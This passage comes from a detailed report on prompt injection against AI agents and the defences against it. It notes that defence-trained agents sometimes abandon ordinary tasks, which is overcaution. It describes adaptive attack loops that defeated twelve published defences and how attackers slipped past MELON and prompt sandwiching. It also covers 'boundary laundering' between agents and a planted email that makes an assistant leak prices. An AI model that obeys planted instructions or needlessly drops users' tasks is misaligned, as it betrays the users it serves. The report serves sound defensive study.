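The first two rows matter most for the defence effect, and only companies that run LLM applications have the data to test them. They would need to publish how many attempts they saw as well as how many they stopped, because a filter's log omits attacks the filter failed to recognise. A better test would compare similar applications with and without a given defence over the same months.

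Checking the labels would take much less work, because OWASP already has the records. Its researchers could draw 300 at random from those filed under sensitive information disclosure and have two people look for what first caused each incident. If they found prompt injection behind 30 of them, the true share among all the records in that category would probably be between about 7% and 13%. The two people would sometimes disagree, and some records would be too brief to settle, but counting the brief ones would help show how much of the ranking is based on records that don't explain what happened.

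### Misinformation

By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top by incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defines misinformation as wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action.

Mend.io sells software for checking code, and its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* offers a plausible explanation for the gap. Security staff are used to thinking about attackers, and these incidents don't involve any. A model gives a wrong answer, and a person or a program relies on it. Mend.io also concludes that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, but that doesn't follow, because OWASP counted incidents and didn't add up losses. A category can have the most incidents even if each one caused little loss.

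The choice of databases probably matters as much as the voters' habits. When a chatbot invents a refund policy because it predicted the wrong words, nobody has exploited it. Most misinformation therefore doesn't meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability and belongs in a database of AI harm rather than a vulnerability database. OWASP's total includes one harm database. Misinformation would probably have ranked much lower if OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, and it might have ranked higher if OWASP had used more harm databases. Its incident rank therefore depends partly on the choice of sources, which is unrelated to how often models are wrong.

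Many harmful errors never reach either kind of database. Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. No company would publish that as an incident. A false answer to a customer is easier to find, since the customer can post a screenshot. The public record is therefore likely to contain too many errors by public chatbots and too few by agents inside companies. OWASP's leaders describe the agents' errors as the most worrying. They argue that a model's output now triggers tool calls and authorises actions, so a wrong answer leads the system to do the wrong thing.

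There is a practical reason to include such errors in a security list, which is that the same safeguard can catch both errors and attacks. Suppose nobody has tampered with Dana's document store, but her assistant misreads it and pays a supplier after 10 days instead of 60. Her accountant and most security staff would call this a mistake. A rule that someone must confirm any unusual payment would catch it as well as a fraudster's instruction, and the person who designs the rule needn't know which one it will stop. Voters who ranked misinformation low may have thought the question was about attacks.

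OWASP classifies wrong output as misinformation, and output that another component uses unsafely as improper output handling. The distinction is unclear when the output is code. Respan reports that the 2026 entry on output handling includes insecure code that coding assistants write at scale. But insecure code that looks correct also meets the definition of misinformation, because it is wrong output that a person believes.

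"Slopsquatting" is another example. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and attackers register the names in advance so that anyone who follows the advice installs malicious code. HackerDNA lists this under supply chain, but the attack depends on a model confidently stating something false, so an analyst who classified incidents by their first cause would choose misinformation. Under that rule, misinformation would gain incidents from two other entries, and prompt injection would gain EchoLeak and every similar case.

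### What counts as a vulnerability

Most of the records OWASP counted exist because an organisation decided that a report was worth accepting. These organisations have their own purposes, and none is trying to measure how common prompt injection is.

MITRE's catalogue has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, and one for the output side, CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output". Both describe mistakes by the people who build the application, so a developer can't dismiss a report under either one as a peculiarity of the model. The two entries should fit EchoLeak well, since the email entered through the prompt and the data leaked through the reply, but Microsoft used neither. So few records are filed under CWE-1427 that counting them would make prompt injection look very rare.

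OWASP's classifiers read the records themselves, so they should catch some cases that a search by number would miss. The 2026 edition also has an appendix that matches each of the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE's catalogue. Invicti points out that the appendix specifies the version of each framework, so later changes to a framework won't silently alter the match. An analyst can use the appendix to get from a CWE number to an OWASP entry, but not to correct a wrong number.

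Bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, have stricter rules. HackerDNA warns its students that many programmes still exclude a model's behaviour, or accept prompt injection only if the researcher can show an effect on a connected system. It doesn't name any programmes, so this is a practitioner's impression, not a survey. If the rule is common, it would still have a large effect on the public record, because researchers who expect a rejection have little reason to report.

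Here is how four reports about Dana's firm might be handled. These are inferences from the CVE definition, the stricter bounty rule HackerDNA describes, and the general purpose of a database of harm.

| Report | CVE register | Bug bounty | Database of AI harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets the website's chatbot to swear | No, nothing confidential leaked and nothing broke | No | Perhaps |
| A user gets the mail assistant to recite a system prompt with no secrets in it | Doubtful | No | No |
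| A supplier's email gets the mail assistant to leak a rival's prices | Yes, if the assistant is a product that other firms use | Yes | Yes, if somebody notices |
| The chatbot invents a discount and the firm has to honour it | No | No | Yes |

Three of the four would be prompt injections under OWASP's definition, but only the third has a good chance of getting a vulnerability record. The invented discount is misinformation and could easily be added to the database of harm.

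A company has sensible reasons to reject the first two reports. Only the person typing was affected, and OWASP says that a system prompt isn't a secret. There may also be nothing to fix, because a model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, and a change that blocks one wording may leave many others. If every successful trick were a vulnerability, the company could never close a report and would spend its time sorting transcripts instead of fixing the flaws that let strangers read people's mail. From this point of view, following planted instructions is a known limitation of language models, like making arithmetic mistakes.

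Researchers who report such behaviour have good reasons too. A data leak harms customers whether the vendor considers the cause a flaw or a limitation. A limitation can also become a serious flaw when the product changes. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear today may make next year's version issue a refund, and if the company rejected the first report, there may be no record that anyone warned it. A vendor may also be able to fix the product even if it can't fix the model, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak without making Copilot immune to planted instructions.

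Requiring reports to show an effect on a connected system is a fair way to decide which ones to pay for. It directs money to the cases that harm people and gives researchers a clear standard. But the rule works badly as a filter on data, because most of the reports it excludes are prompt injections whose consequences nobody has demonstrated yet. Counting only the remaining reports will make prompt injection look rare, even if every company on the list has many cases of it.

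The same rule also affects how flaws are labelled. A researcher who has to prove an effect will put that effect, such as a stolen file, in the report's title and mention the injection further down. The vendor then has good reason to publish the flaw as information disclosure. In the formula, a strict value of $e$ tends to lower $\ell$ as well. The injections most likely to enter the public record are those that had another effect worth naming, and a classifier that reads only the title will count them under that effect.

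## Why defences inside the model mature slowly

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to how hard companies fight them. That explanation works only if companies have an effective defence, as they do against SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after.

Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose suppliers can look up their invoices on the website of Dana's firm by typing their company's name. A carelessly written program pastes the name into a command, with quotation marks to show where it begins and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early and add a condition to the command, and the database may then return every supplier's invoices.

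The established remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

The program sends the name separately from the command, so the database interprets the command without it. If a visitor tries the same trick, the database searches for a supplier whose name is the text the visitor typed and doesn't find one.

This defence is mature because a developer can state exactly what it guarantees and explain why. It doesn't have to recognise attacks, so a cleverer attack doesn't get past it. Developers still forget to use it, but a reviewer can find the omission by reading the code.

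### Why a model has no equivalent

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. His argument has five steps.

1. An injection attack works because a system treats data as an instruction. This is true of SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows.
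2. In those systems, instructions and data are different things to the machine. A database carries out one and stores or compares the other, so a repair can enforce the difference at its root. Some Arm processors do this in hardware, by tagging each piece of memory with its purpose.
3. A language model has no such difference. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.
4. Detecting injections, marking data as data and training a model to put its instructions first all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
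5. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they aren't enough to establish the conclusion. Language models learned the difference between French and English in training, without anyone building it in, and they rarely confuse the two. A model could in principle learn to tell Dana's requests from a supplier's just as well. But nobody can check a learned distinction for exceptions by reading its code, and attackers look for exceptions. David C's wording leaves room for this, since he says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks.

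He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

As with the README, Dana's developer doesn't quite want a perfect separation of instructions from data, because Dana's assistant has to act on some of the requests in suppliers' emails. On the invoice page, the supplier's name is only ever data, and a question mark in the query marks it as such. No developer can specify in advance, with the same precision, which emailed requests the assistant should act on.

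SQL injection declined slowly even though a sound remedy existed, in large part because developers were slow to adopt it. David C says that people first described the attack in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, because few websites were protected. Prompt injection today has no equivalent remedy for developers to adopt.

### Training a model to tell the difference

Researchers have nevertheless tried to train the separation into models. OpenAI's 2024 "instruction hierarchy" trains a model to prioritise instructions from more privileged sources. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that followed.

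StruQ plants an injection in clean data and trains the model to give the same correct response as it would without the injection. SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign use pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that obeys the injection. In SecOPD, the model learns to match a "teacher" model that receives the data without the injection.

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and gets a reward if it does well. A simple reward is

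$$r = u\,(1 - a)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and $a$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The agent earns the reward only by finishing the user's task and ignoring the attacker's. An agent that spots the injection and gives up gets nothing, exactly like one that obeys it, so the score gives it little help in working out what it did wrong.

An agent trained to resist attacks can look secure partly because it has stopped completing ordinary tasks. In one test by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, finished 40.21% of ordinary tasks with no attack present. After training to copy recorded safe actions, it finished 15.46%. After reinforcement learning on the same attacks, it finished 29.90%.

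Filters, which are separate programs that check text before the model reads it, have a similar drawback. On another small model, a filter called PromptGuard cut the share of tasks in which one kind of attack succeeded from 46.19% to 0.24%. But it did so by throwing out the whole document, including the parts the user needed, and the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 31.90% without the filter.

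### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a new defence on a collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. For most of the twelve, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and one of the defences, Model Armor, is a Google product.

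Their automated attacks run in a loop. A language model proposes candidate texts, the defended system processes them, a scoring program rates how close each came to working, and the next round builds on the best ones. In some tests the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model as it went. In others they used an evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising candidates. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

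Each rate below is the share of test cases in which the attack eventually succeeded. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off one kind of text from another | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
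| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tried |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Every case tried |
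| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Meta-SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a test bed of everyday agent tasks with a fixed set of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran those attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

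Attackers can adapt to a defence by exploiting how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call must have come from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that tells the agent not to make the malicious call when it is only summarising. Another defence, prompt sandwiching, reminds the agent of the user's task. A successful attack got around it by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step in that task.

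The human competitors beat all 40 of the researchers' challenges. Nasr and colleagues compared them directly with the automated search on a subset, where the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

These defences may still be useful in practice. The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, the confidence score after every attempt. A criminal emailing Dana's firm wouldn't see those scores. Part of the jump from 2% to 96% comes from allowing many attempts at each task instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, but they show that a near-zero score on known attacks doesn't mean an attacker can't get in.

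### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date because it contains texts that worked on the models of the time, and later developers have seen them, trained on them or designed around them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

He and colleagues' results contain a good example, although they don't present it as one. In all 420 test cases, Qwen3.6-27B, a more recent open model with no added defence, resisted a well-known attack that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. An evolutionary search with up to 248 attempts per task hijacked the same model on 28 of 40 tasks. A company that tried only the well-known attack could wrongly conclude that the model was immune.

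After SecOPD training, the model let through an average of 0.52% of attempts across five kinds of fixed attack, but the search still succeeded on 12 of the 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because they were easier to attack, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, the gap is much too wide for the fixed test to replace the search.

Average scores can also hide a defence's weaknesses. A defence that stops 99 of 100 known techniques has an excellent average, but an attacker only needs the one it misses. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a test that leaves out a technique can overstate protection, however well the test adapts within the techniques it includes. The paper also cites a separate study in which adaptive attackers with full access to the model succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences tested.

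### From one attempt to a hundred

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a success rate of 1% against an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques, and that this still represents "meaningful risk". One reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

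$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, an attacker has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of getting through at least once in $n = 100$ attempts. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. VentureBeat reported how often an adaptive attacker made by the security company Gray Swan beat Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The middle column below shows what the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate.

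| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

(This 63% matches the one above by coincidence.) The formula is nearly right for 10 attempts but badly wrong for 100, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The attack succeeds early on the easy tasks, so later attempts mostly go to tasks where it hardly ever works. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one task in 100 and never on the rest. It would then succeed on 1% of tasks after one attempt at each, and still only 1% after 100.

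When tasks vary like this, the formula gives too high a figure for the average task. But it can also give too low a figure if the attacker learns from each attempt. In the test of Data Sentinel, the attacking model made no progress at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved very quickly. The actual figure after 100 attempts could therefore be above or below 63%, and the only way to measure it is to run the attempts.

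### When more attacks made a weaker defence

If fixed attacks are a poor test, they are probably poor training material too, so developers now use automated attackers to generate new attacks. He and colleagues studied whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence.

The researchers used two existing attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had been trained on. For each copy, they reported the result of the most successful method.

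Attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy of the model trained on PISmith's 7,132 attacks, and on 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's 4,282. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and also tried a third collection of attacks from their own generator, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
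|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying safe actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying safe actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models and gave the worse result in three of the four rows. But two of those rows differ by only one or two tasks, and the gap of eight tasks in the top row could be luck. If the two collections were equally good, a difference at least that large would turn up perhaps 6% to 11% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The study is good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

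The proposed explanation is that the generators repeat themselves. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing it on the next task. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that it met the variety requirement by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) suggests asking any vendor that advertises thousands of successful test attacks how many of them were really the same attack.

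PIPETTE's generator gets an extra reward for attacks that work in a new way. One language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the system sorts the descriptions into a dictionary of basic techniques. Another model then grades how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, from 0 to 1. If the grade is $E$, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A reworded old trick has an $E$ close to 1 and earns almost nothing. Nonsense is new, but it doesn't work, so it earns nothing either.

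He and colleagues used the same grades to check their explanation. They built a dictionary from each generator's attacks and graded how well it explained attacks from an outside collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's also stopped improving early. These results support the idea that the two older generators kept finding similar attacks. However, nobody has checked the grades against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

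The table also shows that a large collection of attacks isn't harmful in itself. PIPETTE collected more attacks than either rival (8,299 for Qwen3-4B), and its collection produced the best defence in every row.

The complete method changes the training too. Before each action, the agent has to check whether the latest outside text contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every tool call it plans serves the user's request. During training, the researchers also compare how likely each word of the agent's response would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the agent had been told to obey. Words that are more likely under the instruction to ignore get a slightly higher reward. The agent therefore gets feedback on where it went wrong, which a single score for the whole task can't provide. After this training, Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of ordinary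 tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it finished with no defence.

Searches of about 250 attempts per task succeeded against the three PIPETTE-trained models on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. The evolutionary search, which was the harder test, succeeded on 5 tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 1 against PIPETTE when both used the same underlying model. On Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded on 12 tasks against SecOPD and 2 against PIPETTE. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with the instruction hierarchy built in, it succeeded on 37 tasks before PIPETTE training and 4 after.

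Those are large improvements, but the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues hijacked Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases, compared with 12.5% in He and colleagues' test. The tasks were different, and the small Llama model in He and colleagues' test often fails at any task, including the attacker's. But Nasr and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their attacks, while He and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters.

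The search also learned from the agent's responses, but it had no instructions about how PIPETTE works and was not designed to beat the two checks. An attacker who knew about the checks would presumably try to make the malicious action look like part of the user's request, which is how Nasr and colleagues got past prompt sandwiching. PIPETTE's rates are best read as what a modest attacker can do before anyone has studied the defence, a stage at which several of the twelve defences also looked good.

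### What current models score

Companies that sell models have begun to publish their own rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. The card compares models on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection.

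| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

Anthropic's rate fell by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while OpenAI's hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of browser agents, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

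Anthropic published these comparisons and makes the model at the top, so an outside check matters. Gray Swan ran one, a large public competition, with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attacks succeeded against every model, and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

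Unlike a real attacker, the competitors could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened, which made their task harder. The total also includes trial runs that competitors never submitted for judging, some of which may have worked. The concealment rule and the trial runs could both have made the rates too low, although Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message.

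Successful attacks increased roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. If the models had had only a few weaknesses, competitors would probably have found fewer new attacks as time went on.

Older figures for Claude models show how much depends on the setting:

- Opus 4.5 lost to 0.5% of attempts in the public competition, but to 4.7% of first attempts in the Gray Swan test with 100 attempts. VentureBeat describes that test as one of coding environments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes it as a benchmark of "very strong" attacks, on which rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.
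- Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, as VentureBeat reported from its system card. When it operated a graphical interface instead, the attack worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Extra safeguards around the model reduced the second figure to 57.1%.
- Opus 4.8, a newer model, lost to 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The attacks came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker.

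Rates from different system cards are hard to compare because attackers improve as well as models. The coding results were much worse for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.6, but a harder test is at least as likely an explanation as a decline in the model. Rates are easier to compare when the developer runs the old and new models against the same attacker, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Different companies' models are also hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which Shade wrote injections for 85 recorded agent sessions, and testers replayed each session on a model called Beam from the point where the injection appeared. The report warns against close comparison with other models, partly because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude. If the attacker in the Opus 5 card's test was also trained against Claude, that probably made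 Claude look worse than it should, so it wouldn't explain Anthropic's lead.

Models have clearly become better at resisting prompt injection. In 2022, one plain sentence was enough to make GPT-3 abandon its instructions. On a test designed to be hard, a single attack on Opus 5 now fails about 499 times out of 500. That is a real gain for Dana, whose assistant reads a few dozen emails a day and rarely encounters an attack.

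A low attack success rate gives less protection against someone who attacks many firms. If the 0.2% rate carried over to real mail, an attacker who sent one malicious email to each of 10,000 companies with the same assistant would hijack about 20 of them. The true number could be almost none or nearly all, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a text that works on one will often work on the rest. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several companies' models.

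These tests also can't show that a defence is sound. We can explain why attacks on a parameterised query fail, but Opus 5's 0% attack success rate in 129 browser scenarios means only that those attackers didn't get through with the time and methods they had. If each attack had an independent 2% chance of working, all 129 would still fail about 7% of the time.

A rate measured on the model doesn't cover the software around it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click with six lines of code and get Claude to read the user's email, documents and calendar. The request appeared to come from the user, so even a model that ignored every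 instruction from a stranger would have followed it.

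## Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

Developers who can't make a model resist every attack can still limit the damage when one succeeds. OWASP built its 2026 list around this idea. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, advise against trying to build a model that nobody can fool. They recommend designing the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". OWASP has also taken on the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to rules that software enforces while an agent runs.

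Such a limit, like a parameterised query, works even when the attack goes undetected. If Dana's assistant has no way to delete mail, an email telling it to delete her inbox fails however cleverly it is worded.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination he had blamed for EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Dana's assistant has all three, because it can open contracts, reads suppliers' emails, and sends replies outside the firm.

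The channel for sending data out is easy to overlook, since a link or an image can be enough. Users can also create the trifecta by connecting MCP servers that each have only one or two of the features. GitHub's official server had all three. It could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also open private code and publish proposed changes that an attacker could then read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

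- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check. C is broader than Willison's third feature because it also covers deleting Dana's inbox, which destroys data without sending any out.

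Meta applied the rule to a hypothetical email assistant and removed each property in turn. The last column shows the same three designs applied to the email that made Dana's assistant leak a rival's prices.

| Property removed | Meta's design | Effect on Dana's leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from trusted senders | None if she trusts her suppliers. If she doesn't, the assistant can't answer them |
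| B | Give the assistant no sensitive data | Stops it. Letting the assistant open only this supplier's file would be enough |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | None, because the supplier was a known contact and Dana pressed "send" |

Dana's assistant arguably followed the Rule of Two already, since it couldn't send anything without her. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning blindly.

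Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. Dana's assistant could look something up on the web and then permanently lose its outside connections before opening a contract. An instruction from a web page might still be in its context, but the assistant would have no way to send the contract to anyone.

An agent without private data can still do harm. Meta's example of an agent with only A and C is a research assistant that fills in forms on any website. An injection could make it post fake reviews, and Meta lists spam among the threats the rule doesn't address.

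### How CaMeL works

The Rule of Two removes a whole capability. A more precise approach keeps all three capabilities and controls which data can reach which action. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model uses the tools, and only a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text.

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this into a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Suppose Dana's assistant uses CaMeL, and she asks it to answer the supplier's question about payment.

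1. The privileged model reads Dana's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. From these it writes a plan in a restricted version of Python, a programming language:

```
email = get_open_email()
passages = search_documents(email.text)
reply = ask_quarantined_model("Answer the question", email.text, passages)
send_email(recipient=email.sender, body=reply)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan line by line. The privileged model has names for the email, the passages and the reply, but never sees what they contain.
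3. The quarantined model reads the email and the passages and writes the reply. The hidden paragraph can still fool it. The search has found the rival's contract, so the reply includes the rival's prices.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. A reply based on several documents can go only to people who may read all of them. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then

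$$R(\text{reply}) = R(\text{email}) \cap R(\text{passages})$$

Dana's firm may read both the email and the contract. The supplier may read only the email, and the rival may read only the contract.

5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A sensible policy for `send_email` requires the recipient to be in $R(\text{reply})$. The supplier isn't, so the interpreter refuses to send the reply or asks Dana first.

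The fixed plan alone would have stopped an order to forward Dana's whole inbox, because no step in the plan does that. It wouldn't have stopped the price leak, because the attacker needed only steps that were already in the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that Debenedetti and colleagues had found the same gap in the two-model design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and to get his address from some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, which the labels and policies are meant to catch.

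The policies can also block harmless messages, because the interpreter tracks which documents went into a reply, not which sentences the quarantined model used. If the search accidentally returned the rival's contract, the same policy would stop the reply even if it mentioned nothing from that contract.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this kind of design mathematically and proves a "noninterference" theorem. Broadly, such a theorem guarantees that untrusted text can't affect any value labeled as independent of it. In one example, a planted instruction can't change a message's subject or body but could change its recipient, because the quarantined model took the address from an untrusted email. However, the address carries a label that a policy can check.

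### What it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a test bed of everyday agent tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. With attacks present, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of 629 cases, compared with 356 for SecureClaw.

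CaMeL's results depend on the setup, and researchers proposing rival designs have little reason to get the best out of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing that output. An ordinary agent can work out the structure from the output itself, but CaMeL needs it in the tool's description, and AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave it out.

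Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Running it on every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models may therefore be better at planning without seeing untrusted data, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

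CaMeL is also much slower than filters and protective prompts, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because a task may require writing a program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model several times.

### Later versions and criticisms

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate work to each other, even if each agent runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database telling agents to email the data to an outside address.

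The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent's planner therefore took the planted instruction as a trusted request and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

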